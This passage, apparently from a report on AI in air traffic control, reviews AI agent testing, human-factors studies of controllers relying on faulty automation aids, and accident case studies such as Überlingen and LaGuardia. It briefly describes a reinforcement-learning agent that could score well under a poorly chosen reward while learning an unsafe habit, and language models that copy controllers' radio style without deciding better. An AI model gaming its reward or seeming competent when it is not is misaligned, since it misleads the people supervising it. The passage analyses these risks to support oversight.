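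The digital twin could support harder tests. Pepper and colleagues explain that it can give an agent the forecast wind while moving the aircraft with a different, hidden wind. It can also vary how aircraft climb, delay a pilot's response or make the pilot misunderstand an instruction. Researchers can simulate radio failures, airspace incursions and cabin decompressions too, but must still set up each one by hand. The college exercises, however, copied the predictable aircraft of the college's own simulator, and *Human-in-the-Loop Testing* leaves exercises with more variable aircraft to future work.

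The twin can simulate a single sector at about 50 times real speed, so running such tests on 1,000 variations of a 30-minute exercise would take roughly ten hours on one computer. Instructors couldn't watch every run, but software could flag those with a loss of separation or an unensured clearance and send instructors a sample.

Live data would include some disturbances that designers forget to simulate. Karp and Iannotta reported in the magazine *Aerospace America* that the project planned trials for 2026 in which an agent would receive the same real-time information as the controllers at Swanwick. The agent would instruct only virtual aircraft, and data could flow out of the operations room but not back in. These restrictions protect real traffic but may also exclude the rarest events. The twin normally starts simulating an aircraft's movements once the aircraft enters the agent's sector.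 If the real aircraft then lost an engine, its virtual copy would fly on normally unless someone added the failure.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

Hawk and Falcon apply methods that people designed. In reinforcement learning, software instead tries actions in a simulator and adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. The behaviour it learns depends heavily on what the reward measures and which situations occur in training.

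Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, trained such agents in Bluebird's twin. An agent learning with small steps tends to issue far too many instructions, such as three successive turns of 10 degrees. The researchers penalised frequent instructions during training and added software that merges small turns like these into a single 30-degree turn command. An agent with five basic actions then navigated about as well as one with 37. Issuing fewer instructions would reduce the load on pilots and on the radio frequency, which is especially useful when either is already busy with an emergency.

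The traffic was very simple. The agents handled two aircraft when learning to steer and avoid conflicts, and one when learning to climb and descend. In the two-aircraft exercises, both aircraft flew at 30,000 feet, so an agent could not separate them by height. The starting positions and routes varied at random, which tests whether an agent has memorised one encounter but not whether it can cope with late or missing data.

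Carvell and colleagues found similar restrictions in earlier research. Some agents could change only speed or heading, and many studies ignored height. One study gave its agent a fuller set of controls but still penalised only actual losses of separation. In the example of A and B, that reward would favour clearing B straight to 25,000 feet whenever the climb went as expected, because the direct climb is quicker. An agent could therefore score well over years of simulated traffic while learning the habit that made Hawk fail.

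*Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026) trains its agents on simplified traffic, which follows two routes that cross at varying angles inside a circle with a radius of about 30 nautical miles. The agents act once a second, far faster than a controller can give instructions by radio, and their aircraft can hover, unlike airliners.

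*Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) shows one way to add bad data to tests of older, rule-based methods. It sets up pairs of aircraft on a collision course, each surrounded by a protected zone with a radius of only 50 metres. It adds random errors to their positions or speeds, and each one-second update has an 80% chance of arriving. The same set-up would suit a learning agent, but the disturbance is mild. If each update is lost independently, the chance of losing any given five in a row is about 1 in 3,000. A failed data link could remove every update for minutes, and a spoofed position could be wrong in the same direction every time. An agent that handles scattered gaps and random noise well might therefore still fail in either of these cases.

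### Language models as controllers

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have a different problem with incomplete or unreliable information. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models as controllers in extended radio exchanges and compared their messages with those of a human controller. Each model did the task twice, once with the true record of the conversation so far and once continuing from its own earlier messages.

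All nine models did better with the true record. The study concludes that errors accumulate because a model that has given one wrong instruction treats it as part of the situation and bases the next instruction on it. Earlier false reports can pull a tracker off course in a similar way. The finding suggests regularly updating the model with an independent record of what aircraft are doing, though that record may be unavailable in a degraded mode.

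The best combination of model and prompt scored 0.31 on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, with 1 meaning identical. The score is a poor guide to safety by itself. "Climb flight level two zero zero" and "climb flight level two one zero" share five of their six words in order, so they score 0.83. But if aircraft A is at 21,000 feet, the first instruction keeps aircraft B safely below it and the second sends B to the same height. A correct instruction in unusual wording could also score badly.

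The researchers therefore also used automated judges. Showing the models a sample transcript made eight of the nine sound more like the human controller but did not improve the scores the judges gave them. The models apparently picked up the style of the radio exchanges without making better decisions. This could mislead a supervising controller, since hesitant or odd phrasing is often the first sign that a colleague is confused. Using a larger model did not solve the problem either, as the largest open model in the test performed worst.

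The study recommends keeping current language models out of the control loop and using them for tasks such as drafting routine messages or screening recordings. Other researchers have let them influence decisions within limits. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) describes systems in which a conventional program works out the possible solutions to a conflict and the language model only filters or ranks them. If every option on the list is safe, a bad ranking wastes some time or fuel. But the program calculates those options from the traffic picture, and if that picture shows an aircraft in a false position, the whole list may be unsafe.

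## Experiments with controllers whose automated aid fails

If an AI system offers a controller only unsafe options, someone has to notice. Human factors researchers have studied this kind of failure for decades by giving people an automated aid in a simulator and then making it fail. Most of the aids in the older experiments did the work of a conventional conflict detector, which projects aircraft forward along their routes. They did not use modern machine learning, so the results reveal more about people than about AI.

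### Out of the loop, too trusting or too wary

*Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, a Texas Tech University thesis, describes how the out-of-the-loop problem appears when automation fails and someone has to do its work by hand. Suppose software has been spacing a stream of arrivals for an hour and then stops. The display still shows every aircraft in the right place, but a controller who has only been watching has to work out that the third aircraft is slowing down and the fourth is not, which they would remember if they had given the instructions themselves. If the fourth is 40 knots faster, it gains two miles on the third in three minutes.

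Over-reliance means using the automation's output without checking it enough, as when a controller takes a conflict detector's silence as proof that there is no conflict. Under-reliance is the opposite error, as when a controller dismisses a true alert because the last five were false. The same controller can make both errors with the same tool in one shift.

### An aid that gets a conflict wrong

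Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, ran two experiments comparing how experienced, fully qualified controllers worked by hand and with an automated aid for conflicts between aircraft. The simulated traffic followed Free Flight, a concept in which pilots share decisions that controllers otherwise make alone. In the first experiment, a reliable aid improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better by hand than with the aid.

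A likely reason is that an aid changes how people search. Sixteen aircraft form 120 pairs (16 × 15 ÷ 2). A controller without an aid has to consider them all, although differences in altitude rule out many at a glance. If an aid lists three pairs, the controller will naturally look at those first, and any conflict the aid missed will be among the other 117.

The result concerns a single conflict, so it is good evidence that an imperfect aid can make qualified controllers perform worse, but not of how often this would happen. The choice of conflict also matters, because controllers would probably notice two aircraft converging head-on at the same level with or without the aid.

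Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, studied mixed traffic, in which some aircraft manoeuvred freely and controllers were no longer responsible for them. Controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable aid than they did manually, but their performance fell significantly when the aid was imperfect. They felt more confident about working without automation when their aid was imperfect than when it was reliable. This confidence might help keep them alert over a longer period, but it did not prevent the drop in performance in the experiment.

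Performance tended to be marginally worse with an aid that missed conflicts than with one that gave false alarms. In 2010 the same two researchers reported serious negative effects from both kinds of error. In an experiment with 32 undergraduates, who had to steer a target and monitor a system at the same time, however, false alarms did more damage than misses. The results may differ because of how easily people can check an alarm. A controller can often dismiss a false conflict alert by looking at two aircraft on the display, whereas nothing draws attention to a missed conflict.

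Later work is more favourable to imperfect aids. *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* describes an experiment with 24 participants and an aid that detected conflicts and advised how to resolve them. As the title indicates, the aid was useful despite its errors. This is consistent with Metzger and Parasuraman, because an aid can raise average performance and still do harm in encounters it gets wrong. Bad advice may also be easier to catch than a missed conflict. If the aid proposes a left turn, the controller can see whether there is another aircraft on the left.

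### Time spent looking at the tool

A conflict detector can also cause problems without failing. In *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014) tried to explain several losses of separation over Sweden in 2011 and 2012 that happened while the detection tool was working as designed. They suggest that controllers face a trade-off, because examining the conflicts on the tool's list leaves them less time to search the traffic for others.

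This is an explanation of past events and not a controlled comparison, but an American simulation supports it. More automation led the data controller, who assists the radar controller in a sector, to look less at the radar display and more at the tool, and it lowered controllers' awareness of the situation. Lundberg, Svensson and colleagues (2015), in *Human-automation Collaboration Strategies*, studied the question in the field by tracking Swedish controllers' eye movements during their competence checks to find out how much attention two such tools received. An AI that produces a longer or more interesting list would presumably make the trade-off worse, even if every item was correct.

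### Does more automation mean a harder fall?

Sethumadhavan, a graduate researcher, compared four levels of automation by training 72 people to use a simple air traffic control simulator and then making the automation fail (General Aviation News, 2009). After the failure, those who had worked with more automation were less able to detect collisions. The participants had learned the task for the experiment, so they did not have years of practice to rely on.

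More automation improves routine work but makes recovery worse when the automation fails. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a tall tree falls harder than a short one. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 18 experiments from aviation and other fields, including those by Sethumadhavan and by Metzger and Parasuraman.

For each experiment, the analysts ranked the conditions by how much the automation did and again by how well people performed. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the rankings match, −1 if one reverses the other and 0 if they are unrelated. Averaged over the experiments, tau was 0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after a complete breakdown (based on nine experiments) and −0.29 for awareness of the situation.

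The effect was much stronger in the six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects an action, where tau was 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. People who still choose their own actions apparently stay aware enough of the situation to continue without the automation. The analysts made this comparison only after seeing the other results, and it rests on at most six experiments, so it is best treated as a strong hint.

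If the hint is right, the boundary falls roughly between EASA's Level 1A, where a system might show a predicted climb path, and Level 1B, where it might propose a heading. EASA considers the controller to have full authority at both levels, but the controller could be considerably less able to take over at 1B.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that these findings apply to complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students. The two researchers also argue that complex technical systems are fundamentally different from simple ones and essentially unpredictable, so laboratory tasks are a poor guide to how professionals will perform. When they tested qualified operators in realistic work simulations, they found little sign of the trade-off.

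Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that this experiment could not settle the matter. They objected to how it measured awareness and thought it might have had too few observations to detect a real effect. They also argued that the operators' subjective reports supported the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning answered in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) that none of the criticisms weakened their sceptical conclusion.

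The meta-analysis itself offers some support for the sceptics. Only three of its experiments used experts, and the one by Metzger and Parasuraman scored zero on every measure, for both routine work and failures, even though its controllers detected one conflict better manually. The scoring could easily have hidden this effect, because it treated any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie and merged several measures into a single ranking. There is therefore evidence that automation can impair qualified controllers' detection of a conflict, but hardly any on whether the impairment grows with each step up in automation.

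### What counts as a failure

Skraaning and Jamieson later argued that experimenters should consider more kinds of failure, and their proposal drew 15 published commentaries. Hora de Carvalho (2024), in *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications*, summarises their four categories. The air traffic examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Category | What goes wrong | Air traffic example |
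|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | One component does not do its job | A conflict detector misses a pair of aircraft |
| Systemic failure | Several components interact badly or fail in a chain | False satellite signals corrupt ADS-B positions, and an AI plans from them |
| Breakdown in interaction | The design does not fit what users expect or can do | The AI silently stops considering aircraft without a flight plan |
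| Human or organisational slip | People misunderstand the system or manage it badly | Engineers disconnect a radar for maintenance without telling the control room |

The conflict-aid experiments mostly belong in the first row. The traffic display is still correct when the aid makes a mistake, so a controller who looks carefully can find the conflict. In a systemic failure, the display and the aid can share the same false data, so looking carefully may not help. Controllers therefore probably perform better in these experiments than they would in a degraded mode that affects the sensors.

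### False alerts in real control rooms

Even when a model is accurate, most of its warnings of rare events are false, so controllers might stop responding to them. Human factors researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for it in real traffic, using radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five American en-route centres. They determined whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course or height in response, how long the response took and whether the aircraft lost separation.

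Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. In a journal version of the analysis, which covered 495 alerts, the rate ranged from 28% to 58% between centres. Wickens and colleagues found no sign that false alerts led controllers to ignore true ones. The centres with the most false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts or slower responses, and losses of separation were no more common there. Controllers had often begun to resolve the conflict before the alert appeared.

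Two studies from the FAA's research centre fit this picture. Allendoerfer and Friedman-Berg (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, also found that when controllers acted on a situation, they had mostly done so before the alert, though they warned that nuisance alerts might desensitise people. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated how many alerts were nuisances:

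| Type of alert | En-route centres | Terminal facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict alerts | 62% | 44% |
| Warnings that an aircraft is too low | 91% | 61% |

These estimates were based on how long alerts lasted, how many received a response and when the response came. This method can't easily distinguish a harmless alert from a true one that a controller wrongly ignored, so it provides weaker evidence than the radar tracks on whether the cry-wolf effect exists. Nuisance rates can be high without doing much harm, partly because some nuisance alerts don't mislead anyone, such as those that occur when a controller has already turned an aircraft away but the software doesn't have that information.

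Much higher false-alert rates occur elsewhere. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), from Cranfield University, examined 315 short-term conflict alerts in West African upper airspace over 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them false, or 99.4% (the abstract incorrectly gives 99.9%). Controllers there received about one alert a day and a true one about every five or six months. The paper raises the possibility that controllers will stop using such a system. The American finding offers little reassurance here, because even at the worst of the five centres roughly two in five alerts were true.

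The American result also does not carry over easily to new AI warnings. The controllers could anticipate conflict alerts because both aircraft were already on their displays. A warning about a flock of birds, or about a false ADS-B position that looks normal, would be harder to anticipate because the display does not otherwise show the hazard. The alert may then be the controller's only information about the hazard, so a history of false alarms could do more damage.

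### How accurate an aid has to be

The FAA wanted to know how reliable an aid must be to help more than it hurts. Its en-route centres use two tools to predict conflicts. Conflict Alert projects aircraft positions two or three minutes ahead from speed and heading. Conflict Probe also uses flight plans and projects up to 20 minutes ahead, but only the data controller sees its warnings. The agency was considering showing them to the radar controller too, but controllers generally believed the probe gave far too many false alerts for that.

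In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) combined 12 experiments on imperfect automation. They estimated that an aid begins to improve performance when about 65% of its responses are correct, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 39% to 72%. They found no dependable threshold for the share of alerts that are true, although controllers experience that share directly.

Even a precise threshold would be hard to apply, because the percentage of correct responses depends on which non-events one counts. Suppose a probe examines 1,000 pairs of aircraft, 10 of them in conflict. It flags 8 of those 10 and 12 harmless pairs.

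| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses, all pairs counted | (8 + 978) ÷ 1,000 | 98.6% |
| Correct responses, leaving out harmless pairs that it rightly ignored | 8 ÷ (8 + 12 + 2) | 36% |
| Alerts that are true | 8 ÷ 20 | 40% |

The same probe is far above the threshold by one measure and below the whole confidence interval by another. Rein and colleagues had this problem with the real probe, which passed comfortably when they gave it credit for a large set of harmless aircraft pairs and failed when they gave it none. They concluded that controllers would have to help decide which pairs to count. Two aircraft at opposite ends of a sector do not test a conflict detector, and a supplier who includes enough such pairs can report almost any accuracy.

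Rein and colleagues built on an earlier review that included only experiments in which users knew the automation was imperfect and could see all the raw data. A controller facing a corrupted traffic picture may have neither advantage, in which case an aid would probably need to be more than 65% accurate to be worth having.

### Advice that resembles the controller's own

European projects have begun to try machine learning with controllers and have focused on making it acceptable to them. In MAHALO (Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation), researchers built a hybrid machine-learning system that detects and resolves en-route conflicts. CORDIS, the European Commission's service for research results, reports in *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems* that controllers were more open to the system when its solutions matched the ones they preferred and when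 it did not add to their workload. They were less willing to accept every proposal or to base decisions on its output without inspecting it first.

The second finding is encouraging for oversight, but it concerns participants' attitudes. The CORDIS account mentions no deliberately wrong advice or AI outages, so it provides no evidence that inspection would have caught a mistake. Checking proposals is also easier in a trial about AI, where it is the participants' main task, than on a busy afternoon when the last 200 proposals have been fine.

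Personalised advice could make mistakes harder to catch. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, explored whether controllers accept automation more readily when it is sensitive to individual differences. Suppose a controller usually resolves crossing conflicts by turning the slower aircraft behind the faster one, and the AI has learned to propose this. If the slower aircraft has a failing engine and cannot hold its height through the longer route, the controller might still accept the proposal quickly because it looks familiar, when an unfamiliar one might have made them stop and think. Researchers could test this by planting the same error in advice that matches each controller's style and in advice that does not.

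### Explanation and a second opinion

Some researchers hope that explanations from the automation can reduce the lumberjack effect. The argument, set out in slides hosted by NASA, is that transparent automation keeps people more aware of the situation, so designers might reduce the harm from failures without giving up the benefits. The slides also include the question of whether this amounts to a "free lunch".

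Explanations of the AI's advice might not help controllers, since reading them takes attention. Even the controllers whose only task was to watch the Falcon agent found its plans hard to follow. An explanation also describes the AI's reasoning from the data it received. If an aircraft's reported position is false, the AI can explain clearly and faithfully why it advised turning that aircraft left, which will make the bad advice more persuasive.

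AISA (AI Situational Awareness Foundation for Advancing Automation) instead used software that checks the other tools. The software stores facts about the traffic in a knowledge graph, a network of objects and the relationships between them, and uses those facts to infer whether a tool's output can be true. For instance, the graph may show that two aircraft are not in conflict when a tool reports that they are.

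Of the European trials described here, AISA's came closest to testing oversight of faulty automation. CORDIS's *AI assistant helps air traffic controllers maintain situational awareness* reports the project coordinator's claim that the software reacted to outputs that did not match reality, which controllers at times failed to do. So some of the automation in the simulations was wrong. The article gives no number of errors or rate of detection, and it does not mention a test in which the checking software itself was wrong or unavailable.

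Controllers in the trial also generally disliked the software's recorded messages, because they expect only pilots to talk to them. Some found that the information came too early. During an emergency, when the radio is already busy, a synthetic voice competing with a pilot could be worse than no message. If false surveillance data had caused a tool to make a mistake, a knowledge graph built from the same data would probably confirm it.

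### Automation that adapts to the controller

SESAR 3 JU's *Operational services and environment description (OSED)* (2024), the concept document for the CODA project (Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant), describes a system that would estimate a controller's workload, attention, stress and fatigue from physiological measurements. The system would also predict upcoming tasks and use both to predict whether the controller is about to be overloaded. If so, it could activate an AI assistant to take over some of the work.

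CODA's plan assumes that reliable AI assistants will exist, including some that make and carry out decisions, and it leaves the connection to real assistants for a later project. CODA as planned therefore could not show how a controller copes when an assistant is wrong or stops working. Its aim was to show that the idea is feasible, at an early stage of technical development.

The assumption matters most in unusual situations. Several of the future uses that the project developed with controllers involve bad weather. A severe storm raises a controller's workload, which would trigger more automation, but it may also take the AI outside the conditions in its training data. The assistant would then take on more work just as its advice became less dependable, and the controller would not be actively controlling the traffic when it was hardest to manage. A safer rule would depend on the condition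 of both the AI and the controller, and would reduce the traffic if neither could manage it. A useful experiment would switch off an assistant a few minutes after it had taken over from an overloaded controller.

### Surprise, numbers and years of practice

Researchers can surprise each controller with a failure only once, because controllers who know that the aid can fail watch it more closely. An experiment with 24 controllers therefore yields only 24 observations of the event that matters most. Suppose 12 controllers work by hand and 12 use an aid that misses one conflict, and that 10 of the manual group (83%) and 6 of the aided group (50%) spot it. A gap that wide would be alarming in a control room. But according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, a difference at least as large would arise by chance about 19% of the time if the aid made no difference, so the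 researchers would have to report no significant effect. A null result from a small group of experts is therefore weak evidence that automation is harmless.

Participants also tend to expect trouble. One failure in a two-hour session is a far higher rate than any provider would tolerate in service. If a controller works 1,500 hours a year and the real system fails once a year, failures in the experiment are 750 times as frequent. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis exposed participants to a failure during training, which preserved some surprise. But people who come to a laboratory to test automation are still likely to watch it more critically than a controller in the fourth quiet hour of a night shift.

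The lack of evidence on skill is more serious than either of these problems. The experiments compare sessions with and without an aid, and all the controllers have learned to do the job by hand. The results therefore cannot show what happens to the skills of someone who has let software resolve most conflicts for ten years, or of a new controller who never resolved many without it. They can show a lapse of attention, but that might disappear as soon as the controller notices the failure.

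Measuring that would require testing the same controllers before they get an aid and then every year afterwards with the aid switched off, and running the same tests at a centre without the aid. The Swedish eye-tracking study shows that researchers can collect data during the competence checks that controllers already take. Adding one unannounced failure to each check would surprise each controller only once a year, but would give a provider with 500 controllers 500 observations a year.

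## What accidents and outages show

Accidents and outages happen on ordinary shifts, with real aircraft and no warning, whereas controllers taking a competence check know that someone is watching. Investigators can often establish to the second what each screen displayed and what each person said.

None of the cases below appears to have involved machine learning. After the LaGuardia collision, Whitley and colleagues reported that, according to the FAA, even the predictive safety tools in American control towers are not based on AI. Any claim about whether better sensor fusion or prediction would have changed an outcome is therefore an inference.

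### Überlingen: a conflict alert missing from the screen

Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Nobody survived. The area control centre in Zurich was responsible for the airspace. The German accident investigators' report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), gives the sequence:

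| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:13 | The Zurich controllers' screens switch to a fallback mode for maintenance |
| About 21:15 | One of the two controllers goes to rest |
| 21:23 | The direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres go out of service |
| 21:29:50 | The Boeing reaches 36,000 feet |
| 21:30:11 | The Tupolev's crew call Zurich, also at 36,000 feet; the aircraft are 64 nautical miles apart on crossing paths |
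| 21:33:24 | A conflict alert appears at the neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe, whose controllers try 11 times to phone Zurich |
| 21:33:49 | The last moment at which an ordinary descent would have preserved separation |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | The aircraft's own collision avoidance systems (TCAS) instruct the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
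| 21:35:00 | An audible alert goes off in Zurich, but nobody notices it |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report their descent; the controller does not hear them |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

Technicians were rearranging the centre's sectors that night. Their work cut the link between the main radar computer and the controllers' screens, so the screens took their data from a fallback computer, which still showed the aircraft's positions but did not automatically match aircraft to flight plans or display conflict alerts. The main computer kept running and could still trigger an audible alert through a separate loudspeaker.

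The visual alert was designed to appear 120 seconds before two aircraft came within 6.5 nautical miles of each other. These two were closing at about 710 knots, so they reached that distance about 33 seconds before the collision, which fits the time of the audible alert. The visual alert should therefore have appeared at about 21:33:00, give or take one 12-second radar update. The controller would then have had nearly 50 seconds while an ordinary descent was still enough. The BFU concluded that the alert would have drawn his attention to the two aircraft in time to prevent the loss of separation.

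The controller knew that the fallback mode required 7 miles of separation instead of 5, but he did not know that it had removed the visual alert, and nothing on the screen indicated this. A memorandum, which he had not read, said that controllers would have to work in fallback mode, but neither it nor the oral briefing explained which functions they would lose.

He was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years. When a delayed Airbus approached Friedrichshafen, he had to move between two workstations with different radio frequencies and map scales. He also tried several times to phone the airport, but the backup telephone system was faulty. Three colleagues assigned to the night's technical work were in the control room, one of them to support him, but he didn't know why they were there.

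EUROCONTROL's simulations showed that TCAS would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed its first instructions. But the Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend on the controller's instruction, and they continued to do so. International rules at the time did not make it clear enough that TCAS takes priority. The controller could not see that the Boeing was also descending until his display updated at 21:35:24, eight seconds before the collision, and by then he had turned his attention back to the Airbus.

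Better prediction alone would probably have made no difference, because computers in Zurich, in Karlsruhe and aboard both aircraft all detected the conflict. A more accurate AI model on Zurich's main computer might have detected it earlier, but its warning would have used the same disconnected link. A model on the fallback computer could have helped if it did not need the flight plans that this computer lacked. A "conflict alert off" message would have been much simpler than either model and might have persuaded the controller to call his colleague back.

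An AI agent with authority to issue instructions could have made the same mistake as the controller, telling the Tupolev to descend just before TCAS told it to climb. To avoid this, the agent would have needed to receive the TCAS instructions directly, but in this case they reached the ground only when a pilot reported them by radio.

### A fuel emergency at Birmingham

On 21 December 2023, a Boeing 787 from Cancún with 301 people aboard landed at Birmingham with less than its reserve of fuel. No equipment failure contributed. *Boeing 787-8, G-TUIB* (2025), the account by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, is mostly about wind, a misunderstanding and a busy controller.

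| Time (UTC) | Event | Fuel remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 07:18 | The crew contact Manchester and join a queue of aircraft waiting for the wind to ease | |
| 07:31 | East Midlands Airport refuses a diversion because of the aircraft's size | |
| 07:40 | An East Midlands controller has learned that the airport can take a 787 after all and calls the crew, but gets no reply | |
| 07:41 | The aircraft leaves for Birmingham | 4,100 kg |
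| Shortly after 08:05 | The crew abandon the landing after a warning of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and declare a fuel emergency | 2,700 kg |
| Second approach | The aircraft lands | 1,250 kg |

After the abandoned landing, a controller told the crew to expect another 25 nautical miles of flying, but they flew 53. A second controller, who was sequencing arrivals, knew about the emergency from the colleague in the next seat but sent another aircraft in first because it was already on the frequency. That aircraft overshot the line of the approach before joining it, which lengthened the 787's route further. Birmingham's own investigation found that the workload was high and complex and that the controller had missed a chance to give the 787 priority.

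The detour used about 400 kg of fuel. The aircraft landed with 1,250 kg, enough for about 20 minutes of holding, while the planned reserve was 1,911 kg, enough for 30 minutes. Flying from the abandoned landing to the runway had taken 1,450 kg, so the crew could not have flown the same route again. AeroInside's *TUI B788 at Birmingham on Dec 21st 2023, landed below minimum fuel* quotes the investigators' conclusion that the lost fuel would have left the crew with fewer options if they had met windshear on the second approach.

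Software that proposes a landing order would probably have helped here. A computer can easily work out a new order, and the controller had the skill to do it but not the time. But the software would have needed information about the emergency. The crew said "mayday" when they first declared it, but not after they moved to the second controller's frequency, so speech recognition on that frequency alone would have missed the declaration. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) uses the incident as the starting point for a hazard analysis of such an aid.

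The same software would not have prevented the mistaken refusal at East Midlands. The unit that monitors aircraft stands there had said the airport could take only two aircraft the size of a Boeing 737, but the control room that allocates the stands could have accepted a 787. An AI planner that received only the first answer would also have ruled out the airport. The refusal mattered because East Midlands had a runway much more closely aligned into the wind.

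### Washington: an alert on display

An army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River at 8:48 p.m. on 29 January 2025, about half a mile from Washington's Reagan National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and the three on the helicopter died, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. The tower's equipment detected the danger and displayed conflict alerts before the impact.

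According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, the NTSB found that a helicopter route ran too close to a runway approach and that the FAA relied too much on visual separation, in which pilots who have the other aircraft in sight become responsible for avoiding it. One controller was covering combined positions during a busy period. The helicopter was above the published altitude for its route, and its crew missed part of a message because of a blocked radio transmission.

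An alert has less effect when the situation it warns of looks normal. Wilson (2026), who led the investigation's group on controllers' performance, discusses recognition of the impending collision together with an "expectation driven process" in the presentation *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*. A controller who expects a helicopter crew to see a jet and pass behind it may assume that a conflict alert reflects a close but planned crossing. If that happened here, an AI model that only detected the conflict more accurately would probably have made little difference.

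A more specific warning might have helped more. Software could have compared the helicopter's altitude with the limit for its route, or predicted that the two aircraft would collide rather than just pass close together. Both would have required accurate altitudes. Controllers' displays commonly show altitude in steps of 100 feet, which is too coarse when only a small vertical gap separates aircraft. Even if the warning had led the controller to radio a better-informed instruction, the crew could have missed it.

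Analysis of old radar tracks could in principle have revealed the danger years earlier, and an AI system could search such data for places where helicopters and jets repeatedly come close. But more evidence of the same kind might not have helped, since the investigation found that the FAA had failed to act on repeated warnings about the risk of a collision.

### LaGuardia: a fire engine without a transmitter

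The collision at LaGuardia on 22 March 2026 is the best argument for better data fusion. Shortly after landing, an Air Canada Express jet with 76 people aboard hit a fire engine crossing the runway. Both pilots died. Whitley and colleagues reported that the two controllers on duty had bad weather and more work than expected.

The airport's surface surveillance system gave no alert because it never reliably tracked the fire engine, which had no ADS-B transmitter and was moving close to other vehicles. Michael McCormick, a former FAA official now at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, told Whitley and colleagues that cameras combined with AI "could have helped" by tracking the vehicle without needing a transmitter.

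This is a reasonable inference, because a camera can distinguish vehicles whose radar echoes merge. It is less certain that the controllers would have received the warning in time. A vehicle that is stopped 30 metres from the edge of a runway and then drives forward at 30 kilometres an hour reaches the runway in under four seconds. If the software responds only to movement, it must detect the vehicle and alert the controller, and the controller must call the crew, within those few seconds. Software that recognised conflicting clearances in radio exchanges could raise the alarm earlier, but only if someone had issued such clearances.

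Bad weather would also have affected the cameras. A transmitter on the fire engine would have been a cheaper and more certain improvement, and it would have helped any AI system too.

### One flight plan stops two computers

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday in Britain, the computer system that processes flight plans for the country's controllers failed for several hours. A single plan for a French Bee flight from Los Angeles to Paris caused the failure. The Independent reported that the plan contained two waypoints with the code DVL, one for Devils Lake in North Dakota and the other for Deauville in northern France. The main system could not process the plan and stopped. The backup then received the same plan and also stopped, according to About Manchester.

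The failed software, which NATS calls the Flight Plan Reception Suite Automated, had processed more than 15 million plans since September 2018, The Stack reported. Even if none of those plans had caused such a failure, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 1 in 5 million at 95% confidence. At around 8,000 plans a day, that rate would mean a failure about every 20 months.

An engineer on site began checks at once. Colleagues contacted the more senior engineer 34 minutes later, but that engineer was on call elsewhere and could not log in remotely because the system could not readily verify the password, Newswav (2024) reported. The journey to NATS's headquarters took 90 minutes. The UK Civil Aviation Authority later published an independent panel's findings as *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). According to the panel's interim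 report, 300,000 passengers had their flights cancelled and about 400,000 were delayed.

The disruption was enormous, but the transport secretary said NATS's preliminary report confirmed that there had been no safety issues (*UK Civil Aviation Authority to launch independent review of NATS technical failure*, International Airport Review, 2023). The software handles flight plans, not radar data, so controllers could still see the aircraft without it. Accepting fewer flights gave them a safe fallback but caused the disruption.

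An AI tool that predicts routes or sector loads would probably have failed along with the same infrastructure, since it needs current flight plans. An AI system that interpreted the plans itself might have worked out that an aircraft approaching Paris was heading for Deauville, but a conventional check of distances could do this too. An identical copy of either system would have been a poor backup. A trained neural network normally gives the same output for the same input, so a plan that the main network misinterprets would normally be misinterpreted by its copy as well.

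A backup works better if it runs a different program from the main system, or at least sets aside a flight plan it can't read and continues with the next. NATS took the second approach. According to Airport Technology, it added filters to exclude plans with the same problem, wrote instructions for restarting the system quickly and asked the manufacturer for a permanent fix.

### Philadelphia and Newark: radar and radio on the same lines

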